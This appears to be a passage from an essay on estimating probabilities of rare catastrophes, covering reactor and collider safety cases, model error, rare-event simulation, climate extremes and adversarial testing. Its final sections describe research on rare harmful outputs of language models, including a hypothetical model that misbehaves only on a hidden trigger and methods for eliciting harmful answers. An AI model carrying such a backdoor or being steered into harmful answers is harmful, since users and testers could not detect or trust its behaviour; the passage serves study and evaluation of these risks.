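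The comparison covers accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, excluding internal floods, so earthquakes and tsunamis do not affect it. Narukawa and colleagues found no single explanation for the gap. Japanese engineers use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases about ten times lower. By one earlier estimate, a backup facility that Japanese plants added after Fukushima roughly halves the calculated risk. Power cuts contribute much more to the calculated risk at American plants, but the gap remains when they are left out.

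They conclude that the low figures reflect the data and modelling choices behind them and do not measure safety directly. Later estimates support this conclusion. Many Japanese plants now have higher estimated rates than in 2004, even though they have added safety equipment since then, so the earlier figures were probably too low. George Apostolakis, a former US nuclear regulator, has called the habit of expecting such numbers Japan's "10⁻⁶ culture". A company that believes its plant already meets the safety target has less reason to improve it.

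Operating experience will not soon show whether the Japanese figures are right. If they are, the 11 reactors together would have an accident of this kind about once in 36,000 years. If the true rates are ten times higher, the reactors would still have one only about once in 3,600 years.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

People survived the reactor accidents and could compare them with the calculations. Physicists assessing disasters that nobody would survive have usually argued that these are physically impossible, not merely rare. Such an argument does not naturally produce a probability.

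One of the first such assessments considered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of global catastrophet had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent reports that he could find no such calculation. The scientists had given physical reasons why the reaction could not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made up the figure.

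The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider raised a different fear. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, and some physicists had suggested that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If the collider made a small lump of this matter, called a strangelet, and the lump had a negative charge, it might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that no such lump could exist or form in the collider, but they also wanted evidence that relied less on theory.

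The Moon's survival is evidence that collisions like those in the collider rarely, if ever, make dangerous strangelets. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If these made dangerous strangelets at all often, one would have destroyed the Moon long ago.

Under the most cautious assumptions in the collider's safety review, the Moon's history is equivalent to about 100,000 ten-year runs of the collider. If each run has a small probability p of causing disaster, the chance that the Moon would have survived is about e^(−100,000p).

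| Chance of disaster in a ten-year run | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 90% |

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high probability of disaster but not a small one. Kent suspects that the reviewers confused the two. They had shown that the Moon would be very unlikely to survive if disaster were likely, which sounds reassuring. But p is in the exponent, so reducing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 is enough to make the Moon's survival unsurprising.

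The first version of the review described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and their revised version tightened the bound to 1 in 100,000. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk at that level would still have meant an average of 60,000 deaths. A risk at another group's bound of 2 in 100 million would have meant an average of 120 deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

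The reviewers considered the theoretical arguments convincing enough without the evidence from the Moon. They may well be right, but the case for safety then depends on how much confidence the theory deserves, which they did not quantify.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to include **model error**, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind a probability is wrong. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The probability in a safety report is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but a decision-maker needs P(X), which also covers the case where the argument is unsound.

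The argument must be either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in only two ways. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is P(X|A)P(A). The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is P(X|not A)P(not A). Adding them gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

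P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. The same doubts would barely change a risk estimate of 10%.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the overall risk in the example is about one in 10 million.

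### How often scientific arguments fail

Nobody has counted the fatal flaws in a large sample of safety reports, so Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know that such mistakes can kill.

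Many of these errors would not overturn a conclusion. A rounding mistake, for example, is unlikely to make a deadly experiment look safe. The error rates are therefore only a rough guide to P(not A), which should count only flaws that would change the conclusion. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is a closer comparison, because expert physicists who knew the stakes calculated the bomb's yield. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

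Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the underlying theory but applied it too narrowly. When Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, the theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Calculations can also fail, as when a bug in a common search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

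Each step in an argument is another chance for error. One safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the study reported.

Ord and colleagues also say that Tegmark and Bostrom demonstrated a flaw in the collider's safety case five years after the machine started. The supposed flaw was that the safety case ignored the observation selection effect. If Thomas is right about that effect, the safety case was sound on this point and the correction was mistaken. Either way, able physicists or philosophers published an error about a catastrophic risk.

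### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

The value of P(X|not A) is harder to justify. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it should be, and the result depends heavily on it. The table varies only P(X|not A) and keeps the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
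| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| Zero | 1 in a billion |

It is fair to criticize the formula for replacing the report's calculation with a guess. But people who take the report's figure at face value are also guessing, because they assume that the risk would be well below one in a million even if the argument failed. They should have to justify that assumption.

If a safety argument is flawed, any reason to think disaster likely or unlikely has to come from the remaining evidence. Dropping a pencil requires no safety report because there is no plausible way for it to destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues add that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so. Physicists could describe how a strangelet might destroy the Earth, which is a reason for more caution. But several separate hypotheses about strange matter would all have to be true for this to happen, so a mistake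 in one argument against it would not make disaster likely.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the more powerful machine that opened near Geneva in 2008, would have to be if the argument for its safety was flawed. They supposed that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths for the experiment and that the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The risk of catastrophe given such a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. The collider's defenders still had to establish that the risk would be this low, although the calculation did not show that the collider was dangerous.

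### What a second argument adds

A second argument can still support the estimate if the first is flawed. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when both are flawed, the overall risk in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion.

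*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 safety report concluded that any such black hole would quickly evaporate, a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. The following year, a pioneer of the theory questioned that prediction.

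In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that black holes should evaporate. If black holes did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this layered structure because each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

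But arguments can have common causes of failure, just as generators can. If the two arguments in the example share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail rises from one in a million to about 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk rises to about one in 10 million. A third argument that shared the assumption would hardly reduce that risk. Kent points out that the theoretical and observational arguments about strangelets are linked in this way, since physicists need theory to work out what cosmic rays would have done to the Moon.

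Independent checks are most useful against mistakes that different people are unlikely to share. Ord and colleagues recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations and that a separate team try to prove the experiment dangerous. These checks should catch many arithmetic errors and some poor models, but they protect much less against a gap in the physics that everyone has learned or a preference that all the experts share. Johnson notes that all five members of the group responsible for the collider's 2008 safety report worked at CERN, the laboratory that was building it.

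CERN had already seen that repeated checks can add little. In 2007 one of the collider's magnet units broke apart during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. If each review had independently had a 10% chance of missing it, the chance of all four missing it would have been 1 in 10,000. Engineers could repair the magnet after the test revealed the fault, but the equivalent test of the black hole argument was to switch on the collider.

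## What simulations can add

Simulation allows a kind of trial and error that would be too dangerous in the real world. Engineers can make a simulated reactor melt down as often as they like without hurting anyone. To estimate the rate of a catastrophe from a simulation, analysts must calculate how often it happens in the simulation, which can take an enormous number of runs. They must also find out whether it would happen about as often in the real world, and extra computing power does little to help with that.

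### Plain sampling and importance sampling

The simplest way to do the calculation, **plain sampling**, is to run the simulation many times with fresh random inputs and count the share of runs that end in catastrophe. If the catastrophe has probability p in the simulation, the typical error after M runs, as a share of p, is

√((1 − p)/(Mp))

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, use this formula to show why plain sampling is impractical for small probabilities. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a typical error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million runs, or 190 years on one computer at a minute per run. Only about 100 of those runs would end in catastrophe.

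Rare-event simulation makes the catastrophe more common in the runs, then corrects the estimate for that change. One version, **importance sampling**, changes the odds of the random inputs. Suppose a plant melts down only if all six of its backup pumps are broken, and each pump is broken one time in ten, independently of the others. The probability of a meltdown is then one in a million, which we can use to check the method. If an analyst makes the simulated pumps break nine times in ten, 53% of runs will end in a meltdown. Each broken pump is now nine times too common, so the analyst counts each meltdown as 1/9⁶, or 1/531,441, of a meltdown. The average over all runs is again one in a million, and about 90 runs give a typical error of 10%.

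Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the general formula. For N runs with altered odds, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run under the real odds divided by its probability under the altered ones. The estimate is right on average as long as every run that could end in failure remains possible under the altered odds. Choosing the altered odds is the hard part. A simulated car journey can involve a new random disturbance at every moment, and the scatter of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbances unless the analyst chooses the odds well.

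### Splitting

**Splitting** copies the simulation runs that come closest to the rare event, without changing the model's probabilities. It dates from the 1950s, when physicists used it to study how particles pass through materials, as Cérou and Guyader (2014) recount in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*.

Suppose a flood wall has six marks, and the town floods if the water reaches the top one. One simulated storm in ten reaches the first mark, and one in ten of those that reach any mark goes on to the next. A storm's probability of flooding the town is therefore 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The analyst estimates each step separately instead of waiting for a single storm to reach all six marks. Storms that reach the first mark become the starting points for new runs, which then diverge because they receive different random inputs. The analyst repeats this at each mark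 and multiplies the six fractions.

With n runs at each stage, the square of the relative error is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n, for each fraction and about 54/n for their product. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes 5,400 runs per stage, or roughly 32,000 in all. Plain sampling would need about 3,000 times as many. For a given number of stages, the error is smallest when all the stages have the same probability, as Bréhier (2015) explains in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*.

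These figures assume that the analyst can draw fresh, independent storms at each mark, a requirement that Bréhier and his co-authors called "a severe limitation" in practice. Copies of a simulated storm share a past and may not have time to diverge. O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, found this problem with heat and heavy rain in an idealised climate model, because weather events are short. Splitting still made the estimates five to ten times faster, so 20 simulated years could provide an estimate for an event expected once in 150 years.

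### How sampling can miss a danger

Steering works only if it covers all the important ways to fail. Suppose an autopilot loses control in an upward gust of more than 5 standard deviations or a downward gust of more than 4.5, and gusts follow a bell curve. An analyst who knows only about the danger from upward gusts centres the simulated gusts on 5 standard deviations upward. After 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of losing control in any one gust is about 1 in 3.5 million, with an apparent error of 2%. The true chance is 1 in 270,000, about 13 times higher, because most of the danger comes from downward gusts.

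The weighting formula is still right on average, but a strong enough downward gust would appear about once in a billion trillion runs, with a weight of more than a quadrillion, so the analyst will never see it. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that in cases of this form the estimate is too low and the scatter between runs does not reveal the error. Cérou and Guyader add that importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling when there are two or more likely routes to the event. Plain sampling would be slow in the autopilot example, but the first failures it found would probably be those caused by downward gusts.

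Such cases are common in machines that have to keep their balance or avoid obstacles. Delecki and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pole balanced on its end, which can fall to either side. The method found falls in both directions, while 200 plain runs of the simulation produced none.

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an estimate. They train a neural network on a first batch of runs to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, then sample around the most likely failures inside it. If the network learns poorly, the boundary is too wide and the bound is too high, which is safer than a bound that is too low. But the bound is guaranteed only if making conditions worse never turns a failure back into a success. An analyst has to know this in advance, even for conditions that no run has tested.

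Splitting can go wrong in a similar way if the analyst copies the wrong runs. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated week-long heatwaves with PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times and get the right answer directly. They then tried splitting with only 400 runs. When they copied the runs that were hottest at the time, as researchers usually do, the results levelled off at heatwaves expected about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting that nothing much hotter was possible. Many of the runs that would have become the hottest were not yet hot when the method discarded them.

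Lancelin and colleagues got much better estimates when they used an AI weather model to forecast each run and copied the runs with the hottest forecasts. These estimates matched those from the 50,000 direct runs, even for heatwaves expected once in tens of thousands of years. But they could tell which of the two methods was right only by comparing them with the direct runs, which would have required far too much computing with a more detailed climate model. They also acknowledge that they did not examine how well rare events in PlaSim represent those in the real world.

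### Forecasts as alternative histories

Climate scientists can study that question better than most, because the weather keeps producing new extremes to compare with their simulations. One of their methods is UNSEEN, short for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles". Forecasting centres run each seasonal forecast many times from almost the same starting conditions, and after a few weeks the small differences have grown so much that the runs have different weather. The centres also run such forecasts for past years to check their models. Researchers pool these runs, treat each one as a way the season could have gone, and count the extremes.

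*An open workflow to gain insights about low-likelihood high-impact weather events* (Kelder, Marjoribanks and colleagues, 2022) describes three tests that simulation runs should pass before researchers use them. The runs must be independent, because 10,000 simulated years that resemble one another give only as much information as far fewer independent years. The model must be stable, meaning its climate does not drift as a forecast goes on. It must also have fidelity, meaning it produces the kind of event in question realistically.

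Researchers test a model's fidelity by drawing thousands of random samples from its simulated data, each as long as the observed record. They calculate each sample's average and spread, and often two further measures of the distribution's shape. The model passes if the same measures of the observed record fall within the middle 95% of the simulated values.

Jain, Scaife and colleagues (2020), in *Current chance of unprecedented monsoon rainfall over India using dynamical ensemble simulations*, applied the method to India's summer rains. According to a summary by Hermanson (2020) in *UNSEEN*, a presentation for Britain's Met Office, they had 113 years of observations and eight forecasting models, five of which passed the fidelity test. These five provided 1,669 simulated summers. In the simulations, the chance of a drought worse than the 1972 record, when rainfall was about 23% below normal,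 was 1.6% a year. The chance of a summer wetter than the 1988 record was 2.6%. A rainfall deficit of 30%, much larger than any observed, occurred about once in two centuries.

By the rule of three, the observations alone show only that the chance of a 30% deficit is below about 2.7% a year. The simulations give an estimate of 0.5%, but the fidelity test provides little support for that figure. A once-in-200-years drought has a 57% chance of being absent from a 113-year record, so a record without one is only weak evidence about whether such droughts are possible. The estimate depends on the models' physics remaining accurate in conditions drier than any they have been compared with.

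Hermanson concludes that the observations appear to understate the chance of extreme rainfall. That may be right, but if the chance of beating the 1988 record were 2.6% a year, the chance of seeing no wetter summer in 113 years would have been only about 5%, so either India has been lucky or the models exaggerate the chance of very wet summers.

### Making extreme events worse

**Ensemble boosting** starts from the worst events a climate model has produced. Researchers go back to a point a few days or weeks before an event's peak, change the humidity of the air by amounts as small as a computer's rounding errors, and run the model again many times. Some of the new versions are worse than the original. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses an example from Paris, in which researchers restarted each of 3 simulated heatwaves from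 12 days, 100 times per day, to get 3,600 new ones.

Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023) used this technique in *Probing the Unfathomable* to simulate heatwaves substantially more extreme than the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which many statistical models had treated as impossible. They selected the simulated events only by local temperature, yet the most extreme ones had an air pressure pattern similar to that of the real event. This is good evidence that the model can produce such heat through realistic physical processes, although the researchers already knew what had happened. They also simulated heatwaves around Chicago far worse than any on record there, which gives the city a specific danger to prepare for.

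The researchers chose unusually hot starting points, so the share of boosted runs that reach a given temperature is not the probability of reaching it. Lancelin and colleagues describe recent work that obtains probabilities by treating boosting as splitting with a single stage.

### The Antarctic heatwave of March 2022

In March 2022, temperatures in parts of East Antarctica rose 30 to 40°C above the average for the month, the largest departure from normal in any heatwave on record. In *Assessing the Likelihood of Unprecedented Antarctic Heat in the Current Climate*, Suitters, Screen and colleagues (2026) used UNSEEN to find out how unusual the heatwave was. They pooled forecasts from two centres to obtain about 43,500 simulated March days, roughly 30 times as many as in the observed record.

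The raw simulations failed almost all the fidelity tests, so Suitters and colleagues shifted and stretched the data to match the observed average and spread. This guaranteed that the simulations would pass the tests of those two properties. The adjusted simulations failed about half of the tests of the distribution's shape, but a test comparing the distributions as a whole found no significant difference from the observations. The weather patterns that brought extreme heat were also much the same in the simulations and the observations. The researchers therefore judged the simulations suitable.

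At its peak, the real heatwave was 25.1°C above average across the study region. The most extreme simulated March day fell at least 7.5°C short of that, so the event's estimated probability from the simulations was zero.

The limited number of runs cannot explain such a large gap. The simulations covered about 1,400 Marches, so even a perfect model that produced no such heatwave would have justified only an upper bound of about 0.2% a year. But the model was imperfect. Although it could very rarely produce high-pressure systems even stronger than the one in 2022, it seems to have lacked the smaller-scale physics that turned this weather into extreme heat at the surface. Cold air usually lies close to the Antarctic ice, beneath warmer air. In 2022 this layering weakened and the warm air reached the ground, a process that the models' coarse grids represent poorly.

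The fidelity tests could hardly have detected this. The region was more than 10°C above average for six days in a row, which is 0.4% of the observed March days. With a record of that length, a test that compares whole distributions detects only differences of about four percentage points or more. One measure of tail heaviness did rise sharply, from −0.37 for 1993 to 2016 to 1.83 for 1979 to 2024, but probably because the longer period includes the heatwave itself. Testing the model in 2021, before the heatwave, would not have given that warning.

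### Larger samples and greater uncertainty

Researchers can reduce their dependence on one model by using several, but then they have to account for the differences between them. Irving, Stellema and Risbey (2026), in *Quantifying the uncertainty associated with extreme weather likelihood estimates*, used past forecasts from a group of climate models to estimate the likelihood of extreme heat and rain across Australia. The samples were large enough to make ordinary statistical error trivial, but disagreement among the models accounted for 60% to 70% of the total uncertainty, and the corrections for their biases for another 30% to 40%. At most locations, the total was at least as large as the uncertainty from observations alone.

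A study that uses a single model leaves out the largest part of this uncertainty, and its error bars can be narrow simply because it has thousands of simulated years from that model. Irving and colleagues conclude that the uncertainties in UNSEEN are different from those in the observational method, but not smaller. Researchers can still check the two kinds of estimate against each other, because estimates from a short record and from a biased model tend to be wrong for different reasons.

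AI weather models have greatly reduced the computation needed to produce large samples. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes 7,424 simulated versions of a single summer. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) applies the same idea to the extreme rainfall that engineers must allow for when designing critical infrastructure.

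These models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, so it is less clear that they can predict weather more extreme than any they learned from. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that in forecasts for 2018 and 2020 they mostly beat the leading European physical model overall but did worse on record-breaking events. *Beyond the record* (2026) argues that such comparisons are misleading because they look only at occasions when the weather turned out to be exceptional, and even a good forecast will usually be too low then.

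*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) avoids this problem by evaluating AI models that give probabilities instead of single forecasts. These models missed far fewer heat records than the European physical system did, though the paper does not rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate. A protector also needs more than a good forecast, because a forecast starts from the weather a few days before the record, while the rate of catastrophes also depends on how often such weather arises. The AI model that guided Lancelin's splitting well gave the wrong frequencies when used alone, even for heatwaves expected about once a decade.

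### Events with no observed relatives

A simulation turns knowledge of mechanisms into probabilities, but researchers can check them only where they have observations. Even with decades of Antarctic temperature records, climate scientists missed a mechanism that mattered mainly in the tail of the distribution. No recorded war between nuclear-armed states has ended in a nuclear exchange, so researchers cannot check a simulation of such an exchange against an observed distribution.

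Researchers can instead test the parts of such a simulation, for example by measuring how fast a virus spreads between animals or how long officers take to assess a false alarm. This catches errors in the parts but not in the links between them. The Antarctic simulations had realistic high-pressure systems but misrepresented the link between those systems and the air near the ground. Reactor assessments also did better on single components than on linked failures.

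Another substitute is to compare models built by different teams. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong and gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Agreement is less informative, because models can share the same error. Suitters and colleagues cite an earlier study in which weather forecasts and a separate climate model both underestimated the Antarctic heat at the surface by several degrees, about as much as their own simulations did.

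Neither substitute measures the chance that a model omits something important, and more runs do not reduce that chance. It is the dominant term in Ord's model-error formula when the calculated risk is very small. A simulation is therefore better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. A million runs may produce no disaster because the model lacks the mechanism for one. But if a run produces a disaster by a route that experts find credible, a protector can look for ways to block that route without knowing its exact probability.

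The difficulty is smaller for software, because engineers can run the real program, such as an autopilot or a language model, and simulate only its surroundings. They still have to decide how often each situation would arise in use. Delecki and colleagues note that engineers usually base these frequencies on real-world data or expert knowledge, and both are scarce for situations that have never occurred.

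## What searching for failures on purpose can show

A simulation can run for years without producing a situation that would make the system being tested fail. Engineers can save time by looking for such situations deliberately, a practice known as **adversarial testing**. They might steer a simulated car towards the hardest bends or hire people to try to get dangerous instructions out of a language model.

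If the search finds a failure, the failure is possible, and nobody needs statistics to prove it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the testers may have looked in the wrong place. The answer depends on the search's **power**, the chance that it would have found a flaw if one existed. If f is the probability of a flaw before the search and s is the power, the probability of a flaw after an unsuccessful search is

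f(1 − s) / (1 − fs)

Suppose a protector thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan has a fatal flaw. If a search finds nothing, that chance falls to 9% if the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing flaw, but only to 47% if it had a 10% chance. The testers would report finding no flaw in both cases, and they often have no good way to tell how likely their search was to find one.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

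Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) how much time a well-aimed search can save. They tested agents on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random starting positions. Testers would have needed more than 300,000 random attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, more than the humanoid had needed for its entire training. A much shorter test would probably have given the false impression that the humanoid never fell.

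An attempt that ends with the humanoid still standing provides very little information about where to search for failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore used attempts from earlier in training, when the same agent had fallen much more often. They trained a neural network on those attempts to predict the chance of failure from each starting position. They then drew many random positions, tried the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this until the agent failed.

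This search typically found a fall by the humanoid in 33 attempts and a car crash in 5, while random testing took about 1,000 attempts to find a crash. In the median case, the search needed 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car.

The search works even if the predictor exaggerates every risk, because it uses only the ranking of the starting positions. But it requires the finished agent to fail in much the same ways as its weaker predecessors. Otherwise it can miss failures, as did a simpler search that Uesato and colleagues tried for comparison. That search replayed the exact positions from which the humanoid had fallen during training. It found no failures for one agent, which had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

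### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

The log of the humanoid search overstates how often the agent falls, because the predictor chose the most dangerous positions. The agent fell in 3% of the logged attempts, but its true rate is about 0.001%.

Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 attempts for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for the car instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to cover all the important ways of failing. They could check the humanoid estimates because they had also run 20 million ordinary attempts, which nobody could do with a catastrophe.

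The predictor also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the researchers could not rank those 36. With guided testing, they quickly found the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. A protector could choose between plans in the same way without knowing the exact risk of any of them.

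### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Engineers can run a small model billions of times, so they can check estimates of how likely quite rare outputs are by counting how often they occur. Large models have so many users that rare outputs matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, an output with a one-in-a-million chance per message would appear about 2,500 times a day.

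*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a problem called **low probability estimation**. Given a model and an exact description of how its inputs arise, the task is to estimate how often a random input produces an output with a particular property, when such outputs are too rare to measure by plain sampling.

The researchers used very small models to test methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular word fragment next. To get the correct probabilities for comparison, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. They selected fragments with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

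Two of the methods searched for inputs that would produce the fragment and corrected for the search by importance sampling. Two others, without searching, recorded the model's internal numbers, known as its **activations**, on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them. The better of these split each record into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. The searching methods gave better estimates overall.

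Wu and Hilton still want methods that do not search, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate, because the function behaves as if its outputs were random. An AI model could in principle contain a similar mechanism and misbehave only when an input contained a particular trigger. Testers who failed to find the trigger would learn almost nothing about whether it existed.

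### Which errors matter more

For the rarest outputs, the searching methods often found no suitable input and therefore gave an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined how to score such estimates. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty that depends on the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers, which someone testing a real system would not have.

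Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It is a **proper scoring rule**, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. They also built an estimator that applies splitting to activations, favouring those that come closest to producing the target fragment.

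When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, this estimator was the best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were treated as much worse, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Someone guarding against extinction might therefore reasonably prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

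These results fall far short of certifying that a model is safe, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. The largest model had four layers, far fewer than a commercial one, and some of the activations that the splitting method found may not correspond to any real text. The probabilities treated as correct are also uncertain, because an output with a one-in-a-billion chance would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a typical error of nearly 50%.

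### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get either a safe or a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They did not try to trick the models.

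| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always chose the likeliest word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Leading commercial models may do much better, but a test that asks each question once would miss rare harmful answers from any model.

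Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then shifted its activations in the harmful direction. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and used importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give a harmful one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

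They also asked another AI model to reword the requests without trying to evade any safeguards. In one case, a new wording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Even a very accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to another wording of the same request.

### A search that misses what it was not looking for

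Liu and colleagues use a method called the **weighted ensemble**, which doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It develops many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, so the method explores more continuations of rare beginnings that seem likely to lead to harm. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total probability unchanged.

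Every word still comes from the original model, so the estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen, though bad groups make it less efficient. In the main example, a small model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of turning the opening of a simple story into a toxic one. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while two poor groupings were less efficient. The reference figure came from about a million ordinary runs, which would have contained only about 13 toxic stories, so it is too imprecise to determine which of the better methods was most accurate.

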